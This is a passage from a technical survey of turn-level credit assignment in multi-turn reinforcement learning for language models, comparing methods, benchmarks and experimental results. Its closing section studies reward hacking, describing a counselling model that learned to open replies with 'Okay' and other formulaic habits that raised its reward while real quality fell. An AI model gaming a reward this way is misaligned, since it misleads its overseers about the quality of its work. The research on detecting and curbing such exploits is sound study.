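where $A^I_l$ compares the turn rewards at turn $l$, $A^O$ compares the outcomes, and $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, discounts what comes later. This is a return advantage with a better baseline. The price is $G^{K-1}$ rollouts for each prompt. With eight replies per state, a five-turn conversation needs 4,096 of them, and all must have the same number of turns.

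Wei and colleagues therefore tested it with only two turns, one to search Wikipedia and one to answer, where it needs no more computation than ordinary GRPO. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model gave exactly the right answer 50.1% of the time with separate rewards and 33.5% with merged rewards. With the outcome reward alone, it scored 0%, worse than before training, because it stopped calling the search tool. Because that run collapsed, the useful comparison is between separate and merged rewards.

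The searches barely improved, scoring 0.39 out of 0.5 with separate rewards and 0.37 with merged ones. Most of the gain must have come from the answering turn, probably because merged rewards also give credit to a wrong answer that follows a good search. With separate rewards, only the outcome affects the answer's advantage.

PPO needs no extra rollouts because it has a critic, which here predicts the return $V_t$ at every token. The algorithm calculates

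$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V_{t+1} - V_t$$

which is the reward just received plus the change in the prediction. The advantage is a discounted sum of these differences from the current token onward. To add turn-level rewards, Wei and colleagues simply placed each one on the last token of its turn.

A language-model judge scored the turns. Across seven question-answering datasets, average accuracy was 44.7% with turn rewards and 43.2% with the outcome reward alone, and training was noticeably more stable with turn rewards. The 1.5-point gain can't be attributed to credit assignment alone, because the judge also gave the policy information that the outcome reward lacked. The share of correctly formatted outputs also rose from 89.5% to 99.9%, which could account for some of the gain, since a badly formatted answer can't score. Turn rewards with PPO also gave the highest success rate on Sokoban,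 a box-pushing puzzle in which a wrong push can be irreversible, but neither Sokoban nor the question-answering tasks involved a user.

### Turn advantages that average to the conversation's advantage

Adding turn-level credit can change how strongly the algorithm rewards a conversation as a whole. EIBench's method avoids this by subtracting each rollout's average turn reward. Li, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Profile-Driven User Simulation via Reinforcement Learning with Hierarchical Rewards for Task-Oriented Dialogues*, get the same effect with a small change to GRPO. They train a user simulator for financial marketing calls, not the system that talks to the user.

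Half of each turn's reward is a score for the whole conversation, which measures how well the simulated user's replies match an assigned personality and background. The other half scores the single reply for coherence, naturalness, lack of repetition and fit with an assigned business concern. The program averages these rewards within each conversation to get $R_i$, then finds the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the $R_i$ across eight rollouts. The advantage of a turn is

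$$A_{i,t} = \frac{r_{i,t} - \mu}{\sigma + \epsilon}$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Averaging $A_{i,t}$ over the turns of a conversation gives $(R_i - \mu)/(\sigma + \epsilon)$, which is the ordinary GRPO advantage for that conversation.

In the worked example, both rollouts average 1/3, so B's middle turn gets −1/3 before the division. This is the own-reward advantage again, and preserving the average gives a question no credit for benefits that appear in later turns. The shared personality score reflects the whole conversation but is the same for every turn.

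Dividing by $\sigma$ is also a weakness. Both rollouts have the same average, so $\sigma$ is 0 and the program divides −1/3 by a number close to 0. Exact ties should be rare with eight rollouts and finely graded scores, but near-ties cause a milder version of the same problem. If the conversations' averages differ by about 0.01 and the turns' rewards by about 0.2, typical advantages are around 20, whereas GRPO's are normally around 1.

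Reinforcement learning raised the simulator's naturalness from 4.46 to 4.97 out of 5 and its match to the assigned profile from 84.3% to 92.6%. Its fit with the business concern stayed at 52%. The reward and the test used the same measures, and Li and colleagues didn't train a version with whole-conversation advantages, so it is unknown how much the turn-level formula contributed.

### Learning to predict the rest

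A learned value function can supply the missing baseline. *ArCHer* (Zhou, Zanette and colleagues, 2024) splits the problem into two levels. At the turn level, one network learns $Q(s,a)$, the expected return after reply $a$ in state $s$, and another learns $V(s)$, the expected return before the system replies. The advantage of the reply is $Q(s,a) - V(s)$. At the token level, an ordinary policy-gradient update makes the tokens of replies with positive advantage more likely.

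ArCHer learns from stored conversations, with updates much like DQN's. It needs several extra networks that depend on one another's predictions, which makes training delicate. *Iterative Policy Optimization* (Jiang, Samanta et al., 2025) tests an offline version of ArCHer on six negotiation games. Its discounted return was 0.01 to 0.15 higher than the untrained policy's in every game. Replacing its small critic with one built on the policy's own language model made results worse in all six, so a bigger critic doesn't necessarily assign credit better.

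*Turn-PPO* (2025) also uses a learned turn-level critic, but within PPO. It argues that the alternatives often require tuning the weights of turn-level credit by hand.

### Branching a rollout at uncertain turns

Instead of predicting what usually follows a turn, a program can go back to that turn and try again. Doing this everywhere leads to the exponential cost of Wei and colleagues' method, so Zong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AT²PO*, branch only where the policy seems unsure. The method works in four steps:

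1. The policy generates ten complete rollouts.
2. The program measures the entropy of each turn, which is high when the policy spread its probability over many possible words, and picks the six most uncertain turns.
3. The policy generates a new ending from each of those turns. The program then repeats the selection once on the enlarged tree.
4. Each ending receives its normalised outcome reward, and each earlier turn receives a weighted average of the values of the turns that follow it.

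This produces 22 endings with roughly the compute of 16 full rollouts, because a branch reuses the beginning of an existing conversation. But the new endings can't be generated until the earlier ones are finished, which makes the process harder to run in parallel.

On search questions that need several steps, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model answered 48.8% correctly when trained with AT²PO, 46.0% with GRPO and 47.0% with the best competing method. Credit assignment accounted for a small part of the improvement. Zong and colleagues started from random branching with GRPO's usual update. Accuracy rose by 2.3 points when they applied PPO-style clipping to whole turns instead of tokens, 0.6 when they branched at uncertain turns, and 0.5 when they assigned credit by giving each turn its own value.

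They also tried subtracting the value of the preceding turn, which is closer to the textbook advantage, but accuracy fell by 3 points. One likely reason is that a turn with only one continuation has the same value as that continuation, so the difference is zero wherever the tree doesn't branch, and most turns receive no training signal. The version that worked best uses the value itself, which is a smoothed outcome reward.

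Zong and colleagues didn't test conversations. Branching would work with a user simulator that can resume from a saved history, but a real person can't return to turn 3 and forget what followed.

### Simulating the next few turns

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, score a reply by simulating what happens next. For a reply $m$ to the history $h$, the reward is

$$\text{MR}(m \mid h) = \mathbb{E}\left[R^*(h, m, \text{simulated future})\right]$$

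where $R^*$ adds a score for the task to a judge's rating of how engaging the conversation was, then subtracts a penalty for length. A full simulation of every conversation would be expensive, so the program looks at most two turns ahead and averages three samples. Scoring one candidate reply can still take six further turns from the model and the simulated user. A benefit that arrives after the second turn doesn't count.

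In one example, a user wants code to split a text file into words. One reply is a program based on guesses about what the user wants, and the other is a question about which tokenizer to use and how to handle errors. If scored immediately on the task, both replies get zero, because the program is wrong and the question contains no program. After two simulated turns, the question has led to correct code and scores much higher.

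Wu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, partly with direct preference optimization on pairs of replies to the same history, which avoids the problem of diverging conversations. In simulated document writing, the look-ahead reward gave better documents, shorter conversations and more engagement than the same reward without look-ahead. They report an average relative improvement of 18.5% in task performance. On maths, the best trained version reached 16.5% accuracy, compared with 12.5% for the model prompted to be proactive.

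The evaluation also included a study with 201 people recruited online, which is rare in this field. Each participant wrote a document over at least eight turns with an anonymous assistant, which was either the original model, the original with the proactive prompt, or the trained model. Participants using the trained model were 17.6% more satisfied than those using the original and spent 10.4% less time. Of those using the trained model, 56.9% rated their document at least 9 out of 10, compared with 39.3% of those using the original. Between turns 6 and 9, ratings fell for the original model and rose for the trained model.

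This is good evidence that the training as a whole helps people, but weaker evidence that looking ahead helps, because no participant used a model trained on immediate rewards. Some participants also complained that the assistant asked for information they had already given. In a separate test, the trained model asked for clarification on 53% of ambiguous questions, up from 16%, but answered only 72% of clear questions directly, down from 90%.

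### Preferences between whole conversations

People often find it easier to choose the better of two conversations than to score either one. Shani, Rosenberg and colleagues based their 2024 method, MTPO, on such choices. According to Jiang and colleagues, MTPO collects preferences between entire conversations as the policy changes, and updates the policy by mirror descent, which limits how far each update moves it. Like the whole-conversation advantage, a preference between two conversations doesn't show which turn made one better. Jiang and colleagues add that comparing long conversations in pairs is often impractical.

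A common, less demanding approach was to reuse preference methods designed for single replies. *Regressing the Relative Future* (2024) describes how researchers took a logged conversation, treated everything before the last reply as fixed context, and trained the policy only on that reply. This creates a mismatch called covariate shift, because the history contains someone else's replies during training but the policy's own replies, including its mistakes, during use.

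The method in that paper, REFUEL, continues the conversation twice from the same point and trains the policy to predict the difference in future reward between the two versions. This comparison holds the earlier conversation fixed and includes the consequences of a reply, but it requires two rollouts for every state.

Later methods often use simpler feedback. The survey *Beyond Single-Turn* (2025) covers multi-turn versions of two preference methods, DPO and KTO, in which a reward model ranks complete chains of reasoning. KTO needs only a good-or-bad label for each example, not a pair. Even crude feedback on whole conversations is a serious baseline. In Jiang and colleagues' six negotiation games, a multi-turn KTO trained only on whether each conversation ended in agreement beat PPO in all six and scored highest in one, a game about dividing camping supplies.

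### Is it enough to optimise one turn at a time?

Training on one reply at a time is simple and needs no user in the loop. Yu and colleagues trained their policy this way, with rewards derived from hindsight labels. Jiang and colleagues prove that this kind of training can still account for the rest of the conversation. Let $Q^\pi(s,a)$ be the expected return if the current policy $\pi$ gives reply $a$ in state $s$ and then continues as usual. If a new policy $\pi'$ chooses replies whose average $Q^\pi$ is at least as high as that of $\pi$'s replies in every state, its return over the whole conversation is at least as high too.

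The proof looks at one reply at a time. Let $g(s)$ be the average $Q^\pi$ of the new policy's replies in state $s$, minus the average for the old policy's replies. A standard identity then gives

$$V^{\pi'} - V^{\pi} = \mathbb{E}_{\pi'}\left[g(s_1) + \gamma g(s_2) + \gamma^2 g(s_3) + \dots\right]$$

The left side is the gain over the whole conversation. The right side adds up the gains from individual replies in the states the new policy visits, with later ones discounted. If none of these gains is negative, the total isn't either.

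Their algorithm, IterPO, applies the theorem in rounds. In each round, the latest policy collects a batch of conversations, a reward model learns to predict the discounted return after each reply, and GRPO then trains the policy on single replies scored by that model. The conversations can be with real users because the GRPO step doesn't need anyone to respond to the replies it trains on.

In the experiments, the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model played both sides in four rounds of 400 conversations each. The control also trained one turn at a time, but with a discount factor of 0, so its reward ignored later turns. The table shows discounted returns on new scenarios.

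| Negotiation | Untrained | No look-ahead | IterPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selling on Craigslist | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Splitting a sum of money | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Dividing books, hats and balls | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| Dividing camping supplies | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Job offer | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.35 |
| Project alliance | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.65 |

Looking ahead clearly helped in three games but made little difference when the two sides were only negotiating a price. In the division of books, hats and balls and in the job negotiation, the trained policy made more moves that help only later: it revealed its preferences less often, made more use of what the other side had said, and conceded on issues that were worth less to it. Part of the improvement came from reaching agreement sooner, which earns a higher discounted reward, but the final deals also improved in all six games.

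In Wei and colleagues' search experiments, accuracy was 29.3% when they cut each rollout into separate training examples and rewarded each turn for its own quality, compared with 44.7% for the same kind of rewards on complete rollouts. The policy earned high turn rewards but gave poor final answers, as can happen without look-ahead. But splitting rollouts also lowered accuracy when they used only the outcome reward, from 43.2% to 33.5%. Short-sighted turn rewards can't explain that drop, so splitting a conversation evidently causes other practical difficulties too.

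Even a perfect $Q^\pi$ measures a turn's value given that the *old* policy continues the conversation. Suppose the old policy asks when the traveller needs to arrive and then ignores the answer. The question correctly has a low value under $Q^\pi$. It becomes valuable only once the policy has learned to use the answer and a new reward model has learned from the resulting conversations. So although one round can guarantee that the policy gets no worse, reaching the best policy may take many rounds.

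A learned $Q^\pi$ also has errors. If it is never off by more than $\epsilon_Q$ and GRPO optimises it perfectly, Jiang and colleagues' bound for the setting they used in their experiments becomes

$$V^{\pi'} - V^{\pi} \ge -\frac{2\epsilon_Q}{1-\gamma}$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$ and errors of up to 0.05, the new policy could be worse by as much as 1.0, the entire reward for selling an item at its full listing price. The measured results were much better than this worst case. The bound limits how much worse the new policy can be, but it doesn't guarantee an improvement. A fuller version of the bound includes a term for staying close to the old policy, which can offset the errors, but the experiments left that term out.

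The larger problem is that $\epsilon_Q$ has to cover every reply the policy might give. The reward model was trained on the old policy's conversations, and if that policy nearly always offered a train in the same words, the model's predictions for other replies are unreliable. GRPO then favours replies whose scores are too high. If 16 candidate replies are equally good and the model's errors have a standard deviation of 0.1, the one with the highest score will look about 0.18 better than it is. As the policy moves towards such replies, users respond in ways absent from the training conversations, and the model's errors grow in the states the new policy visits.

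Jiang and colleagues give this as their reason for collecting fresh conversations after each round instead of repeatedly improving the policy against one reward model. They also suggest varying the assistant's tone, length and use of emoji during collection to train the reward model on a wider range of replies. The returns would then come from the more varied policy rather than the one being trained, which would require a statistical correction that their simple method avoids. In their experiments, they refitted the reward model every round, so the results don't show how long a policy could safely train against an old one.

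## Whether it matters which turns receive the credit

Giving each turn its own credit is worthwhile only if some turns affect the result much more than others, the available signal identifies those turns, and the policy learns better when they receive most of the reward. There is good evidence that turns matter unequally, but it is less clear that reward models can identify the important ones. Concentrating the reward on those turns made the policy worse in the most careful experiment on the question.

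### Do some turns matter more than others?

The best evidence is still the experiment in which Li and colleagues replaced one reply at a time. Just under a third of the replacements improved the result and most made no difference, so the turns weren't equally important.

However, more than one turn was often to blame. Of the 151 conversations that improved when a reply was replaced, 100 had at least two replies whose replacement helped. A method that blames a single turn would miss the others. The effects were also somewhat unstable. Li and colleagues measured the largest effect in each of 60 conversations twice more, and only 72% of these effects had the same direction all three times.

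Baidya, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *When Evidence is Sparse*, had three language models review failed conversations and rate each turn's relevance to the failure. The average rating was high for 4.7% of turns in customer-support conversations, 5.4% in appointment booking, and 11.3% for agents operating apps. The first highly rated turn came, on average, 73% of the way through the support conversations and 84% of the way through the booking ones.

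Li and colleagues' replacements showed no such pattern, likely in part because the tasks differ. Another likely reason is that a judge looking back notices where a failure became visible, which may be long after it began. Suppose the user in the running example mentions at turn 4 that they must arrive before noon, and the system does nothing about it. A judge might well blame turn 4, although the premature booking at turn 1 caused the problem.

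### Can reward models find the important turns?

In *AgentProcessBench*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this directly for agents that use tools. They collected 1,000 runs by five models, and human experts labelled all 8,509 steps as correct (+1), neutral (0) or incorrect (−1). The experts also labelled later steps incorrect if they depended on a mistake, until the agent fixed it or moved on to an unrelated subtask. In the running example, the premature train booking would get −1 and the hotel booking +1, even though the conversation fails.

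Fan and colleagues then asked 20 language models to label the same steps. The table shows some of the results for two of the four task sources: τ²-bench, where an agent helps a simulated customer, and the multi-turn part of the Berkeley benchmark. The top row is a simple baseline calculated from the published shares of correct steps.

| Judge | Steps, τ²-bench | First mistake, τ²-bench | Steps, Berkeley |
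|---|---|---|---|
| Calling every step correct | about 66% | – | about 77% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, thinking | 83.4% | 63.6% | 81.8% |
| GPT-5.2, thinking | 75.2% | 53.6% | 64.9% |
| Qwen3-30B, thinking | 71.8% | 61.6% | 73.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 58.5% | 42.8% | 64.9% |

The best judge is clearly useful on τ²-bench, but several judges agree with the experts less often than the baseline does. Even those judges can be more informative than the baseline, because it never finds a mistake. Finding the first mistake matters most for assigning blame, and it is harder than labelling steps in general. The figures for finding it also count a judge as correct when it reports no mistake in a run that has none. The models date from early 2026 or before, and newer ones would probably do better.

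The step labels did help models choose among finished attempts. DeepSeek-V3.2 in thinking mode picked a correct attempt out of eight for 56.6% of questions when it judged only the final result, and for 64.2% when it also used its step labels. The published percentages all match whole numbers of questions out of 53, so this gain amounts to four questions.

People can find turns hard to label too. Fan and colleagues' annotators agreed on 89.1% of steps, a kappa of 0.77, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. They could see labels from three language models, but a separate group without this help still matched 84% of the final labels. Turns are much harder to label in conversations about a personal crisis. In *DistressBench* (2026), clinicians reached a kappa of 0.64 when they graded the final reply against a rubric, but only about 0.03 when they labelled each turn of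 the same conversations. A reward model trained on such labels would have had almost nothing consistent to learn, and the researchers withdrew their turn-by-turn analysis because of the low agreement.

Other benchmarks cover conversation more broadly. *Establishing Reliability Metrics for Reward Models in Large Language Models* (2025) includes a test with 80 open-ended, multi-turn prompt sets. Several reward models did no better than chance on it, and some did worse. *InterMT* (2025) compares judges with people on nine dimensions, for single turns and whole conversations that mix text and images. *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (2026) checks an automatic evaluator against people's satisfaction with individual replies, on a scale from 1 to 5.

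Most of these tests, like the expert choices used to check ITPO, measure how good a turn is rather than how much it changed the result. A more direct test would compare a reward model's scores with the effects of replacing replies, which Li and colleagues measured.

Agreement between judges cannot replace such a test, because judges can share the same bias. Yu and colleagues found that different language models gave similar importance ratings. Fan and colleagues found that the strongest commercial model and the strongest open one both called too many steps correct. Two judges that called every step correct would agree perfectly but be wrong about a third of the steps on τ²-bench.

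### The random-turn control

A method that targets credit both chooses particular turns and concentrates the reward on fewer of them. *Coverage, Not Targeting* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) separates these two changes by adding a control that moves the concentrated credit to random turns. If targeting works because it finds the right turns, moving the credit should make the policy worse.

The experiment used a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and trained it on the retail tasks of τ²-bench, where the agent has to exchange items, change orders and so on. A program compares the shop's final database with the correct one. In each repetition, the untrained model produced one batch of 48 rollouts, and a separate copy of the model was trained on that same batch with each version of the reward.

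The graded reward measured progress towards the correct database, and GRPO turned it into one advantage $A$ for each rollout. The versions then divided $A$ differently. With even credit, every turn gets the full $A$, as in ordinary GRPO. With credit on progress turns, turn $t$ gets

$$a_t = A \cdot \frac{p_t}{\sum_j p_j}$$

where $p_t$ is the progress in the database at that turn. The random version calculates the same values and assigns them to random turns.

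The test score is the share of required database changes that the agent got right on new tasks, not the share of tasks it completed.

| Reward | Turns that get the credit | Score |
|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 0.522 |
| All-or-nothing | All | 0.484 |
| Graded | All | 0.563 |
| Graded, three levels only | All | 0.560 |
| Graded | Progress turns | 0.510 |
| Graded | Random turns | 0.513 |

Partial credit for the task made the largest difference. The graded reward beat the all-or-nothing reward by 0.079 (95% confidence interval 0.009 to 0.149), and rounding the grades to 0, 0.5 or 1 kept almost all of this gain. Coarse grades are enough because their main use is to break ties. On average, 90% of rollout groups contained different rewards under the graded versions, compared with 65% under the all-or-nothing reward.

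Concentrating the graded reward on the turns that made progress cancelled the gain. The rate of complete success showed the same pattern. It was 36.7% before training, 40.3% with credit spread evenly across turns, and 34.0% with credit concentrated on the turns that made progress.

The comparison between progress turns and random turns is less certain. Zhou and colleagues ran the random version four times and the others five times. On the four shared runs, random turns scored 0.014 higher, with an interval from −0.07 to +0.10. The experiment showed no benefit from crediting progress turns instead of random ones, but it doesn't rule out one as large as 0.07, which would be larger than the 0.053 lost by concentrating the credit.

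### One visible change at the end of a long chain

Zhou and colleagues attribute the result to what the database check can detect. To exchange an item, the agent must look up the customer, retrieve the order, find the replacement product and enter the exchange. Only the last step changes the database. In 98% of rollouts, all the measured progress fell on a single turn, while success took five to eight dependent steps. In every successful rollout they checked, the final entry used order, item or product numbers that the agent could have got only from earlier lookups.

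They call the share of the chain that the checker can verify turn by turn the *verifier information density*:

$$V_d = \frac{k}{C}$$

Here $C$ is the number of steps that success depends on, and $k$ is the number of those steps whose correctness the checker reveals. With $k = 1$ and $C$ between 5 and 8, $V_d$ is about 0.12 to 0.2. Booking a train has the same structure, since asking "When do you need to arrive?" and searching the timetable change nothing in the database.

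Zhou and colleagues built a small simulation to find out when targeted credit would start to outperform even credit. Each episode had 12 turns, and a hidden subset of them formed a chain in which a turn counted only if the policy had also got all the earlier ones right. Total credit was the same in every version. Targeted credit scored 0.43 lower than even credit when the checker revealed none of the chain, 0.11 lower at a density of 0.75, and 0.36 higher when the checker revealed everything. The two methods scored equally at a density of about 0.81, and changing the length of the chain moved this point only between 0.75 and 0.91.

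The crossover has appeared only in the simulation. Zhou and colleagues tried to raise the density for a real model by supplying information about which lookups were correct, but concentrated credit still did no better than even credit.

The explanation also treats every necessary step as equally in need of reward. That suits the simulated policy, which has to learn every step from scratch. But a language model may already retrieve the order nearly every time, in which case rewarding that step teaches it little. An ideal advantage would be close to zero there and large at the step where the model often goes wrong. Equal credit is a sensible default when nobody knows which step that is, but it isn't optimal.

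### Does the harm come from concentration?

The finding held on the Berkeley benchmark, whose checker examines the state after every turn but registers only about two of five or six steps, a density of roughly 0.4. Over eight runs with an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, concentrating credit on the registered steps lowered the success rate by 3.6 points compared with even credit, and concentrating it on random turns lowered it by 3.4. With ToolACE-2-8B, a tool-using model from the Llama family, concentrating credit on the registered steps lowered the rate by 4.8 points over 32 runs, with an interval from 3.3 to 6.3.

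All of these comparisons also differ in total credit. Even credit gives every turn the full advantage, so a ten-turn rollout receives ten times as much in total as it does in the concentrated versions. On τ²-bench, a cap on the size of each update largely offset this. Zhou and colleagues then tested the effect of the total directly with 20 further runs on ToolACE-2-8B. The table gives the difference in success rate from an even split of the same total, which gives each of $n$ turns $A/n$.

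| Turns that get the credit | Total credit | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|
| The one with the most visible progress | $A$ | −4.8 |
| About three visible to the checker | $A$ | −1.7 |
| About three at random | $A$ | −0.3 |
| All five or six tool calls | $A$ | +1.0 |
| All turns, full advantage each | $nA$ | +3.3 |

Spreading credit over more turns gave better results, as the theory predicts. But with the total held equal, crediting three random turns worked practically as well as crediting all of them, which doesn't fit the paper's title so well. This makes sense because random choices reach every part of the chain over many rollouts, so on average they push the policy in the same direction as an even split, with more noise. By contrast, crediting only the visible steps always leaves out the lookups.

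So at least part of the harm may come from consistently choosing the wrong turns, in which case targeting does matter. The 1.4-point difference between the visible and random turns is too small to settle this, and the test had no version that credited a single random turn. The last row also casts doubt on the random-turn result from the Qwen runs on the same benchmark. Crediting random turns lowered the score there by 3.4 points compared with full even credit, but in the ToolACE runs, reducing the total credit alone lowered it by 3.3.

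A simple change to the update avoids the problem. In five runs with the Qwen model, Zhou and colleagues credited each turn in proportion to all the progress from that turn onwards, much like the return advantage. This version had the highest success rate of the eight they compared. It was 4.5 points above crediting only the visible steps and 2.5 points above splitting the same total evenly, though the 2.5-point difference could be due to chance. A turn-level reward that registers only bookings is therefore much less of a problem if the algorithm also credits the turns that led up to them.

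All these results describe a single policy update. Zhou and colleagues stopped at one because the updated policies would start to generate different rollouts, which would confound the comparison. But practical training takes many updates, and targeted credit could fall behind at first and catch up later, or the reverse.

The measurements are also noisy. Retesting the same four trained models on τ²-bench changed their scores by between −0.04 and +0.16, so the paper compares only versions tested together. The effect disappeared for a 4-billion-parameter model that completed the chain of lookups in only 24% of rollouts, compared with about 70% for the larger model. Every task involved tools and a program that checks the final state, and none depended on whether a reply was clear, kind or persuasive.

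### Why targeted credit did better in conversations

In the conversational studies, targeted credit usually won. Both Yu and colleagues' direct attribution and normalised ITPO beat giving every turn the same reward.

The most obvious explanation is that the text contains more information than the database. A judge reading a whole conversation can recognise that a question about arrival times led to the right booking. If its judgements are right, the judge raises what Zhou and colleagues call $k$. Yu and colleagues' results support this explanation, because their gain disappeared when the same judge rated each utterance without seeing what followed. Whether the information density of these judges is near 0.8 is unknown, because nobody has measured it.

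The training method may matter just as much. Yu and colleagues' reward model compared possible replies to the same history, and GRPO scales the reward differences within each group of replies, so even a turn of little importance can produce a full-sized update. Giving credit to one turn doesn't stop another from being trained. Their experiment therefore tests how well the reward model ranks replies, and provides little evidence about how to divide a fixed amount of credit across a conversation. Spreading credit evenly was also a weak baseline, since it left the policy well below its starting score.

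Yu and colleagues had no random-turn control. Wang and colleagues came closer to one with their random shares. Normalised ITPO beat these on all three tasks with both GRPO and RLOO, and its lead with RLOO was 2.5 to 7.0 points. This is the best evidence so far that choosing the right turns helps in conversation.

Random shares aren't a full control, because they may have been less concentrated than the learned ones. In a four-turn conversation, the largest random share averages 52%, while the softmax can easily give one turn 90% at the temperature used. Not every plausible way of targeting credit beat random shares, either. With RLOO, the tutoring policy answered 30.0% of maths problems correctly when the shares were random and 28.9% when a language-model judge chose them.

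A proper control would be easy to run. Researchers could calculate the shares as usual, shuffle them among the turns of each conversation and train on the result. For Yu and colleagues' method, they would shuffle the importance ratings before training the reward model. If the policy did just as well with shuffled credit, the improvement would have to come from something other than finding the right turns.

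## How policies exploit turn-level rewards

A method can identify the right turns but score them wrongly, and the policy learns from these errors as readily as from accurate scores. This results in reward hacking, where the measured reward rises while the quality it was meant to measure stays the same or falls.

Scoring every turn gives a policy more chances to exploit a judge's errors. Suppose a judge overrates any reply that begins with "Okay" by 0.1. If the turn rewards add up, a policy that opens all eight replies this way gains 0.8, more than the 0.5 for booking the right hotel. Turn-level scores also make the error easier to learn to exploit. When an outcome reward jumps between 0 and 1, a difference of 0.1 takes many conversations to detect. But when GRPO compares 16 replies to the same message that are otherwise equally good, the opening word determines which ones get a positive advantage.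 Dividing by the group's standard deviation then turns the 0.1 difference into a full-sized update.

Potential-based shaping makes errors in the turn-level rewards cancel out by the end of the conversation, but this helps only where a separate, reliable outcome reward defines the goal.

### Where the errors come from

The premature train booking could receive too high a reward for three reasons. A learned reward model may have picked up an accidental pattern in its training data, such as higher scores for cheerful openings. A judge may accept the claim "I've booked the train you asked for" even though the user never asked for a booking. A simulated user may answer "Great, thanks!" where a real traveller would have objected, so even an accurate score would be for a conversation that wouldn't have happened. These problems need different remedies, since retraining the reward model won't fix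 a simulated user that never objects.

### A counselling model that learned to say "Okay"

The most detailed account of a reward model failing in conversation dates from October 2026. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model to write a counsellor's next reply to a patient. The reward came from a preference reward model, which learns from pairs of replies in which someone preferred one to the other. Its scores $r$ for a preferred reply $y^+$ and a rejected reply $y^-$ in the conversation $x$ have to predict that choice:

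$$P(y^+ \text{ preferred}) = \sigma\big(r(x, y^+) - r(x, y^-)\big)$$

A reply that scores one point higher than another should therefore win 73% of the time. The preferences came from annotations by clinical psychologists.

Baldo and colleagues measured actual quality with MindEval, a benchmark in which the model counsels 50 simulated patients for ten turns each. A judge rates the conversations from 1 to 6 on five criteria. The score rose to 3.69 and then fell to 3.37 by the end of training, while the reward kept rising. The table compares the best checkpoint with the average over the last 50 of the 200 training steps. The last column shows a run with penalties for exploited patterns.

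| MindEval criterion | Best | Last 50 steps | Last 50 steps, with penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical accuracy | 3.66 | 3.54 | 3.73 |
| Ethical conduct | 4.13 | 3.98 | 4.32 |
| Assessment and response | 3.60 | 3.37 | 3.72 |
| Relationship with the patient | 3.76 | 3.51 | 3.79 |
| Natural, unformulaic language | 3.29 | 2.52 | 3.66 |
| Average | 3.69 | 3.39 | 3.84 |

Formulaic language accounts for half of the drop in the average, but every criterion fell, including clinical accuracy.

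By the end of training, about 60% of replies to new conversations began with "Okay", up from almost none. Over 90% showed at least one of 20 patterns the researchers' method had identified, and the average reply showed more than four. The model stacked several questions in one reply, offered lists of options, explained the science behind simple exercises and repeatedly assured patients that they needn't do them perfectly. When one patient said that praying was all they could do, the model began with "Okay", praised prayer, repeated the patient's worries in a list and asked whether they wanted to talk about something else. Given the same message, the version trained with penalties asked what the patient was praying for.

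Each of these habits is acceptable in some replies. A counsellor may sensibly say "Okay" or offer two options. The habits become a fault when the policy uses them regardless of what the patient has said, and a reward model that scores one reply at a time can hardly detect this.

#### Penalties that change during training

Baldo and colleagues' remedy, Dynalize, adds penalties as the exploits appear. Every five training steps, a large language model reads 32 recent replies with their reward scores and looks for flaws in the replies that training is reinforcing. It can propose one new penalty at a time, and needs evidence from at least two different prompts. Another check rejects penalties that duplicate existing ones. A smaller judge then tests every reply against the current list, and the reward becomes

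$$r = r_{\text{model}} - 0.5 \times (\text{number of penalties triggered})$$

A reply that triggers one penalty needs a reward-model score 0.5 higher to break even with a reply that triggers none. A reply with that lead is predicted to be preferred 62% of the time. The program drops a penalty once none of the sampled replies triggers it.

With these penalties, the MindEval score peaked at 3.92 and ended at 3.80, a smaller decline than without them. The penalised policy had a lower average reward-model score, 0.92 against 1.00, even though its replies were better. In story writing, nearly every story contained the word "galactic" without penalties, and adding them raised the final benchmark score from 54.8 to 60.5 out of 100.

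The same language model, GLM 5.2, wrote the penalties, played the patients and graded the conversations. Two other judges regraded the same conversations and found advantages of 0.46 and 0.64 points over the last 50 steps, compared with 0.45 from the original judge, so the result doesn't depend on one grader. But no patients or clinicians evaluated the trained models. The method is also slow, because a habit has to be visible before a penalty can target it. In the penalised run, "Okay" spread just as it had without penalties until a penalty explicitly targeted it.

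#### Retraining the reward model

A more obvious fix is to correct the reward model. Baldo and colleagues added about 15,000 pairs to its original 30,000 or so training examples. In each new pair, the preferred reply triggered no penalty and the rejected one triggered at least one. A policy trained on the new reward model exploited that model too, mostly through different patterns.

The original reward model agreed with human preferences on 78.48% of test pairs and the new one on 78.61%, yet policies could exploit both. Ordinary accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how a reward model holds up once a policy optimises against it. The preferred replies in the new data had to score in the top quarter under the original model, so the data corrected that model's known faults but passed on its other biases. Fresh comparisons by psychologists might have worked better.

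### The same exploits over several turns

Training on whole conversations could plausibly have prevented the problem, because a reward model given the history can detect that the last three replies also began with "Okay". Baldo and colleagues tested this by letting the policy write up to four replies to a simulated patient. The reward model scored each reply given the conversation so far, the mean of these scores was the reward for the rollout, and every reply in the rollout received the same advantage.

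The MindEval score again rose and then fell while the reward kept rising. Several exploits recurred, including stacked questions and menus of options.

The experiment combined turn-level scores with a whole-conversation advantage, so it doesn't show whether separate advantages for each turn would have reduced or increased the exploitation. Averaging the scores removes any benefit from prolonging the conversation, but not the benefit from repeating a trick. If "Okay" adds an undeserved 0.1 to a reply's score, using it in one of four replies raises the mean by 0.025, and using it in all four raises the mean by 0.1. The experiment also had no outcome score that could have discouraged this. All four scores came from the same reward model, with the same biases.

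Penalties kept the MindEval score high here too, but the program deducted each one only once per rollout, however many replies triggered it. After the first "Okay", the next three brought no further deduction.

### Fooling a judge

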